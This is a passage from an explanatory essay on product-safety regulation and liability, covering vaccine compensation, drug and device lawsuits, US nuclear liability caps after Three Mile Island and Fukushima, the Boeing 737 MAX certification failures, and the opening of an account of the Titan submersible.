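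Driving vaccines off the market is unusually harmful because they also protect unvaccinated people by reducing the spread of disease. Congress responded with a no-fault scheme in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax, now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds it. Claimants apply to a federal court and need not prove negligence or a defect. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, claimants must prove causation. The Act caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. Claimants must use the scheme first but can reject its decision and sue, although *Bruesewitz* bars claims that the vaccine should have had a safer design. The scheme has paid more than $5 billion. It kept manufacturers in business but weakened their financial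 reason to develop safer versions, so the pressure to do so comes mainly from regulators.

### Approval as a defence in court

Outside the vaccine scheme, whether approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits depends largely on the wording of the statute. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic under New York law after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest procedure for medical devices, and a 1976 statute forbids states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury's finding of negligent design would impose such a requirement, so the suit failed. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer has broken the FDA's rules.

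*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method and it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which mentioned the danger but did not rule out that method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded $7.4 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had not passed a clause like the one for devices to cover prescription drugs, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without prior approval. A manufacturer can escape such a claim only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

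The majority in *Levine* also gave a practical reason for keeping lawsuits available. The FDA had about 11,000 drugs to monitor, and manufacturers usually learn about new side effects first. If approval ended their liability, they would have less reason to look for side effects or act on them. The opposing argument is that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA must also consider the patients the drug helps, and that warnings against every conceivable risk can deter useful treatment.

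The Court later ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients generally cannot sue makers of generic drugs for an inadequate warning, because those makers must use the brand-name drug's label and cannot strengthen it on their own. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. A patient with Levine's injury could therefore win millions from the manufacturer if the pharmacy had supplied the brand-name drug, but nothing if it had supplied an identical generic.

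## Nuclear power: licensing with capped liability

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power station without a licence, and federal law limits what the owner must pay if an accident harms the public. Congress set the limit in 1957 because insurers would not cover the largest accidents and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Most of the people such an accident could hurt are third parties.

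### Why companies would not build

Federal law reserved nuclear technology for the government until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, had to both license and promote the new industry. Companies were cautious because the first plants were sure to produce more expensive electricity than coal plants did, and a serious accident could ruin the owner. In 1957 the AEC estimated that a worst-case accident near a major city would kill 3,400 people, seriously injure 43,000 and destroy about $7 billion of property, according to EBSCO.

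Insurers had no accident record on which to base premiums, and only a handful of reactors across which to spread the risk. Even by pooling their resources, they could offer only $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. Electricity companies and equipment makers such as General Electric had far more than that to lose. Both groups indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the industry's regulator commissioned for Congress. Congress wanted reactors, but the threat of lawsuits was deterring wealthy firms from entering the industry at all.

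### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operator of each large reactor to buy all the private liability insurance on offer, which was then $60 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million. The act capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million, or about 8% of the property damage in the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case.

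In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a fund provided by the operators, who pay into it only after an accident. If the damage exceeds the private policy of the plant concerned, every operator owes an equal amount for each of its large reactors, initially up to $5 million. The 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982. Eighty payments of $5 million, plus the $160 million of private insurance available by then, came to $560 million, so the government's promise to pay lapsed for large reactors. Inflation had meanwhile cut the real value of the liability limit by about 70%. Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and it has since risen mostly in line with inflation.

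| Year | Private insurance | Shared fund | Government | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | none | $7.3 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | none | $16.3 billion |

The current figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site has $500 million of private insurance, and operators would owe up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, plus a 5% surcharge if the money ran short. Operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The authority to cover new reactors on these terms runs until 31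 December 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

The Act also directs claims to the operator's insurance, which protects anyone who may be legally liable, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Victims can bring their claims to the operator without first working out whose mistake caused the accident. If regulators find that an accident released substantial radiation and did substantial damage outside the site, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. Claimants then have to prove only their losses and what caused them, which amounts to strict liability.

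This arrangement spares victims a long dispute among contractors. It also means that a supplier whose faulty part causes a meltdown need not fear bankruptcy from the public's claims, so its incentive to be careful comes more from its contracts, its reputation and the regulator. Japanese lenders to a $40 billion plan for reactors in Tennessee and Alabama have still asked for written protection against liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

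If claims look likely to exceed the limit, a federal court takes control of the money, and the parties need the court's approval to pay out more than 15% of that money. The court can set priorities among victims and reserve money for illnesses that appear years later. The president must send Congress a plan for "full and prompt compensation", but the Act does not specify a source for the extra money. Congress could tax the industry, use public funds or pay less than the full amount.

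Residents near two planned power stations in North and South Carolina argued that the limit was unconstitutional because it could leave them uncompensated. A trial judge agreed. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed his decision without dissent. It held that the limit was a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors. It also held that an assured fund, together with Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out, was a fair substitute for an uncertain right to sue.

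### What the licence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, when Congress separated regulation from promotion. It must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, whatever that costs the operator. It can demand more protection only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the traditional procedure, a company obtains a construction permit, builds the plant, and then obtains an operating licence. NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant, and the agency can fine an operator or shut a reactor down.

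The early licensing system was much looser. The AEC's 1955 rules required "reasonable assurance" of safety but gave little guidance on what counted as safe, because engineers were still trying out very different designs. The agency also issued provisional construction permits before applicants had submitted all their technical information. It expected them to settle the remaining safety questions by the time the reactor was ready, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period. By then a company would have spent most of its money, which must have made it harder for officials to refuse a licence.

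Liability insurance is a condition of the licence, so an operator cannot save money by going without it. Licensing rules also affect who wins in court. After most accidents, victims still have to show that the operator breached a duty of care. Most federal courts treat the NRC's limits on radiation doses as the measure of that duty, so an operator that has kept within them will usually win. This gives the NRC's limits much more weight than the FDA's approval of a drug label had in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

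### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and researchers found no detectable effect on the health of workers or neighbours.

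Insurers had $140 million available. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers' adjusters advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. Test cases by residents who blamed radiation for their cancers failed for lack of scientific evidence, and the last litigation ended only in 2003.

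The insurers paid about $71 million in total, of which Arceneaux and colleagues attribute $42 million to claims and $29 million to expenses. The private policy covered all of it, so no other operator had to contribute to the shared fund, which no American accident has yet drawn on. This was a good result for families who needed money in the first week, but it is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a large release, because very little radiation got out.

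Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times as much as the insurers paid to third parties and their lawyers. An owner therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, even if the public's claims would cost it little.

### Why operators watch one another

Other companies also paid for the accident, although they had done nothing wrong. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. Utilities that owned reactors of the same make had to shut them for modifications and buy replacement power. Every operator had to retrain staff and alter control rooms, and the NRC later required each site to carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, for cleaning up after an accident. Investors anticipated some of these costs. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that shares in utilities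 with nuclear plants fell further than shares in other utilities.

Nobody knows exactly how much the accident added to the industry's costs. Construction had been getting slower and more expensive for years before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Within nine months of the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and executives see how their own compare with the rest. The industry's mutual property insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Inspectors from other plants know the work well and can criticise poor management even when it breaks no specific rule.

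The shared fund gives operators a further reason to support such inspections. If the yearly chance of an accident large enough to exhaust the fund were one in a thousand across the whole industry, the expected cost would be about $166,000 a year for each reactor. Joint inspections that halved the risk would save $83,000 a year per reactor, or almost $8 million across all 95. Operators might therefore pay together for a programme that none would pay for alone. Concern about how another Three Mile Island would affect public opinion and regulation is probably a much stronger motive.

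Peer pressure within the industry sometimes works only when a regulator backs it, as the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) showed in *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's own institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives retired early.

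### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law holds nuclear operators strictly liable and does not cap what they owe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the accident above $200 billion.

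TEPCO had insurance or equivalent security of only ¥120 billion for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Although it was one of the largest electricity companies in the world, it could not pay the rest of the compensation it owed. The Japanese parliament therefore created a public fund that borrows with state backing and passes the money to TEPCO for compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the money over several decades. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of it. Victims received far more than TEPCO could have paid alone, but taxpayers took on interest costs and the risk that the company would never repay.

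Unlimited liability had not made TEPCO cautious enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the roughly six metres that the plant's defences allowed for. Managers asked for further study and built no new protection. Whether this was reckless depends on how seriously they should have taken the forecast, and the courts disagreed about that. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order because it judged the forecast too unreliable to require immediate action.

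An American accident on the scale of Fukushima would also exceed the limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site released radiation and each counted separately, the limit would be $47.8 billion, roughly half of its figure for Fukushima.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents and either victims or taxpayers carry that risk for them. Economists have tried to estimate what the missing insurance would cost:

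| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | about $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | about $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | about $600,000 |

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy from capped liability by inferring the chance of a huge accident from what insurers charged to cover smaller ones. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation, which reduced the estimate by almost nine-tenths. The Congressional Budget Office considered its own estimate imprecise but thought the subsidy was less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

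Such estimates vary because they depend on events that have almost never happened. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years. If that refers to all 94 operating reactors, as seems likely, it means about one chance in 19,000 per reactor per year. They also report estimates of $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on the site, for the economic damage outside the plant in the most extreme accidents. The industry's cover would be enough for the lower figure, so there would be no subsidy, but it would fall about $40 billion short of the higher one. If one core accident in ten reached the higher figure, the expected uncovered loss would be roughly $200,000 per reactor per year. If every core accident did $200 billion of damage, the expected uncovered loss would be nearly $10 million per reactor per year.

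Supporters reply that the Act has cost the public almost nothing in more than sixty years. That is true of payments so far, but a government that guarantees against a rare disaster will usually pay nothing for decades. Their better argument is that even with unlimited liability, a utility could not pay all the damages from an accident as costly as Fukushima. Its victims would have to compete with its other creditors. The shared fund at least assures them of about $16 billion.

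The limit may also make operators less careful. An operator with one reactor would contribute about $166 million to the shared fund after its own accident, the same as a careful competitor with one reactor. That would cover about 0.3% of the damage from a $50 billion accident. The operator would still lose its plant, so it has good reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to pay for equipment that only reduces the harm to its neighbours once a meltdown has begun.

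The regulator can order precautions that capped liability gives operators too little incentive to take, but it does not always do so. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American reactors of similar design to install stronger vents that release pressure from the containment building. Its staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material on the way out, which would mainly have protected people living nearby. The industry objected to the cost, and in 2015 the commissioners voted not to proceed with a rule on filters, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) recounts. The vote may have been right, since filters are expensive and accidents rare, but an operator liable for all the harm would have had its own reason to consider them.

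The case for the limit therefore depends on a strict and independent regulator, but in 2026 the NRC was loosening its rules. It proposed shortening licensing hearings and no longer requiring plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The Trump administration had also dismissed a commissioner and required the agency to get the White House budget office's approval for its rules. Supporters of the changes say slow licensing has held back a clean source of power for little gain in safety. Critics fear a return to the 1950s, when the government both promoted and regulated the industry.

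The balance matters most for the small reactors that several companies now plan to build. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not take part in the shared fund. Their operators need at most $74 million of private insurance. The government covers damage above that, up to a total liability cap of $560 million, the same sum Congress chose in 1957.

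## Boeing 737 MAX: when the manufacturer certifies its own work

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in 2017, but Boeing employees had made many of the safety findings on the agency's behalf. Most of the dead were passengers, who cannot judge an aircraft's flight controls, just as patients cannot judge a drug. A third party also died, a diver who was recovering bodies from the Java Sea.

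### How the FAA certifies an airliner

A new model needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that its design meets federal safety rules. The manufacturer and the agency agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to show that the design meets each one, by analysis, ground tests or test flights. It then does this work and submits the results, and someone must decide whether they are good enough. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots need. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

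Federal law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private people. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt with the agency directly. Since 2009 Boeing has been authorised as an organisation, so the company selects and manages the employees who act for the FAA. American carmakers have even more freedom, since they certify their own models.

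Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people when the MAX crashed, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA set up with NASA and nine foreign authorities.

The FAA certified the MAX as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, rather than as an entirely new design. For a derivative, the agency generally reassesses only the changes and the areas they affect, so the rules that applied to the MAX dated from various years between 1967 and the 2010s. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. Every other Boeing airliner has one, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The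 Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. It fitted the 737 with larger engines, which had to sit further forward and higher than the old ones. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

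The first version of MCAS operated only in steep turns at high speed. It required both a high angle of attack and strong acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed the acceleration signal. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single false reading could now trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

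Engineers classify a possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. A "hazardous" failure may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. A "catastrophic" one, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be a hundred times rarer, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", a milder class, in ordinary flight, and as hazardous only in more extreme conditions. It assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions a thousandth of the time, so the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the hazardous target:

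10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating reliability. Both accidents began in ordinary flight, where Boeing had given the failure the milder rating. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

The ratings also depended on pilots stopping a false activation quickly. Boeing assumed they would take one second to notice it and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, a movement they could correct. In ten seconds it would move the full 2.5 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what fault to expect. The panel found no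 research supporting that figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer.

### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator sessions would have taken time and cost its customers money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them. In June 2013 Boeing employees therefore agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that emphasising a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

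In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA, which did not fully understand the system, then decided that pilots needed no simulator training. When Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing persuaded it that its pilots did not need any.

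Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had recognised the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing's procedures discouraged reports to the FAA by requiring employees to try to settle a problem within the company first. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

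### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which saved the aircraft. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or how the crew had stopped it.

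The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS, which most pilots heard about only when Boeing wrote to airlines a few days later. That December the FAA predicted that the system could cause 15 crashes over 30 years, an average of one every two years (Tyree, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit*). It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, because both the agency and Boeing expected pilots to follow the instructions.

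Before the first crash, knowledge of the danger was scattered among Boeing's employees, which makes it hard to say whether the company was reckless. Afterwards Boeing and the FAA both knew that one faulty sensor could lead to a crash, so the case for recklessness is much stronger.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots cut power to the stabiliser as the FAA had instructed. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand-operated wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day. The European Union and Canada followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

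### Where the investigations differ

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee blamed Boeing for concealing information and putting schedules ahead of safety, and the FAA for being too close to the company. Managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing also delivered aircraft knowing that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of them. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

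The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which concentrated on the certification process, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed designs, but that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Boeing's documents described it in fragments, and the company did not update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer.

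The accident investigators gave more weight to events outside Boeing and the FAA. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS and the information missing from the manual, but also a Florida workshop's faulty calibration of the sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor, and that the pilots' failure to reduce engine power had also contributed to the crash.

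Pilot error and poor maintenance may explain why these two aircraft crashed and others did not. But Boeing had relied on pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS while keeping most of them unaware that the system existed. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the crew that survived a false activation the previous day had an extra pilot to help. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

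### Whether delegation was to blame

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The international experts on the Joint Authorities Technical Review were more cautious, although AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that they had reached the same view. The experts noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and said that with adequate oversight the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

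Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator can match a manufacturer's expertise. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation had also coincided with an excellent safety record, with airlines worldwide averaging one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

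Boeing's employees had the expertise, and some identified the problems with MCAS years before the crashes. But they worked for Boeing, and their concerns did not reach the FAA. An FAA official without their expertise who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could still have asked what would happen if that sensor failed. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then handed them to Boeing's certification unit.

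Ending delegation would not have been enough, however. The FAA itself made the decision on pilot training, and got it wrong because it lacked information. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. The main mistake was probably delegating the assessment of a new and powerful system before the agency understood it.

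### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The agency may not delegate findings about critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf and assign them FAA advisers, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

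The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. In its review summary, the FAA (2022) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as safety problems. The new software compares both sensors and activates only once per event. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column, and they must now train in a simulator.

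The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to every MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, which was a manufacturing error rather than a fault in the certified design. A month later, experts conducting a review required by the Act reported that Boeing's procedures still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns. The FAA took over final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and began returning some of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

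### Why other countries relied on the FAA

Under a 1944 treaty and later agreements, the country where a manufacturer is based takes the lead in certifying its aircraft, and other countries largely accept the result. Europe's regulator, for example, checked only selected features of a Boeing, and the FAA did the same for an Airbus. This avoids repeating years of work, but one authority's mistake can spread around the world. Both crashes happened outside the United States, to airlines whose governments had accepted the American certificate.

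Foreign regulators were less willing to trust the FAA's judgment afterwards. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the technical review as a blow to the agency's long-established primacy. Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the new pilot training. Europe's regulator conducted its own review of the flight controls, waited until January 2021 to let the MAX return, and pressed Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data. It also said it would examine future Boeing models more closely itself. Canada required a procedure for silencing a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

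### The criminal case

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) breaks down the settlement:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million |
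| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million |

The airlines received about 70% of the money, and the fund came to about $1.45 million for each person killed. Prosecutors considered the misconduct the work of particular individuals, so they did not require an independent monitor, according to PubKGroup. They put only one person on trial, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022.

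In May 2024, four months after the Alaska Airlines accident, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, as the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case without a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay or spend about $1.1 billion, including roughly $445 million more for the families and $455 million for safety, quality and compliance.

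Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, letting it escape further punishment. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reported that many families objected, although Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 supported the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Judge O'Connor found the objections compelling but concluded that he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. He dismissed the charge in November 2025.

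The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court ruled on 31 March, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that the court had no authority to review the dismissal itself. It refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction over the crashes, although prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

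### What Boeing paid

Boeing settled almost all the families' civil suits on confidential terms, so the total is unknown. In 2021 it accepted full liability for the Ethiopian crash and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages, so juries have had to decide only how much compensation to award. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports verdicts of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. The August award went to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish UN employee. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that his widow then heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

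If the families of all 157 victims of the Ethiopian Airlines crash had received the average of these awards, Boeing would have owed about $5.6 billion, roughly half its 2018 profit. Boeing could have paid that. The grounding cost it far more, which it estimated in January 2020 at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the criminal penalty it later paid. The company had a strong financial reason to make MCAS safe, but its managers did not believe that MCAS was dangerous. The threat of liability has little effect on a risk that decision-makers underestimate, especially if their own rewards depend on the schedule. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the plane's chief engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

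Boeing still faces other claims. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in a suit by the Southwest pilots' union, which seeks wages the pilots lost during the grounding, as Tyree reports. In July, another appeals court overturned a ruling that let investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

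## The Titan submersible: operating outside certification

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its owner, OceanGate, a company in Washington state, charged $250,000 for a place on the dive. Unlike the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, Titan was never certified by anyone.

The dead were Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who was piloting; Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French expert on the Titanic wreck; and three passengers, Hamish Harding, Shahzada Dawood and Dawood's son Suleman. All were aboard as the craft's maker or its users, so none was a third party. Third parties bore other costs, including those of a four-day search. The fullest account comes from the US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation, which reported in August 2025.

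### What classification involves

Classification societies are independent organisations that write technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them. Governments and insurers rely on their findings. The American Bureau of Shipping has classed about 100 submersibles since the 1960s. It reviews each craft's design, certifies the materials, and sends surveyors to check the construction and tests. The surveyors then return periodically for as long as the craft stays in class.

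OceanGate never asked the Bureau to class Titan, which had a hull of carbon fibre. The Bureau's rules for crewed hulls covered metals such as steel and titanium, and no major society had rules for deep-diving hulls of carbon fibre. A new material could still qualify through a procedure published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The builder has to test full-size hulls at several times their working pressure while an independent body watches. It also has to pressurise a hull repeatedly to its working pressure. If the hull survives N cycles, the number of dives it may make is

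N/2 − 1,000

Approval for just 50 dives would therefore take 2,100 test cycles. OceanGate put its final hull through four tests in a pressure chamber.

The company defended its choice in a February 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't Titan Classed?" It argued that operator error causes most accidents and that classification does not check how a crew behaves. It also complained that approval of a new design could take years, and called having to educate outsiders about each new idea "anathema" to rapid innovation.

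The point about operators is correct, but it is a reason to add other checks to classification, and OceanGate's own checks were weak. Its safety manual required staff to cancel a dive after three serious problems, yet investigators found no record of a cancellation under this rule. No former employee they interviewed could name the company's safety officer. The complaint about delay is stronger, because rules written for familiar materials do slow the use of new ones. In this case, however, the delay would have come from testing how many dives the hull could survive, which OceanGate did not know.

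### The hull, the viewport and the alarm

Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical metal hull, which spreads the pressure evenly but typically holds no more than three people. OceanGate wanted to carry five in a craft light enough to transport cheaply. It therefore built a carbon-fibre cylinder about 2.5 metres long and 13 centimetres thick, glued a titanium ring to each end, and closed the ends with titanium domes. The water pressure at the Titanic wreck is nearly 380 times atmospheric pressure. DNV, another classification society, considers carbon fibre unsuitable for heavy compression.

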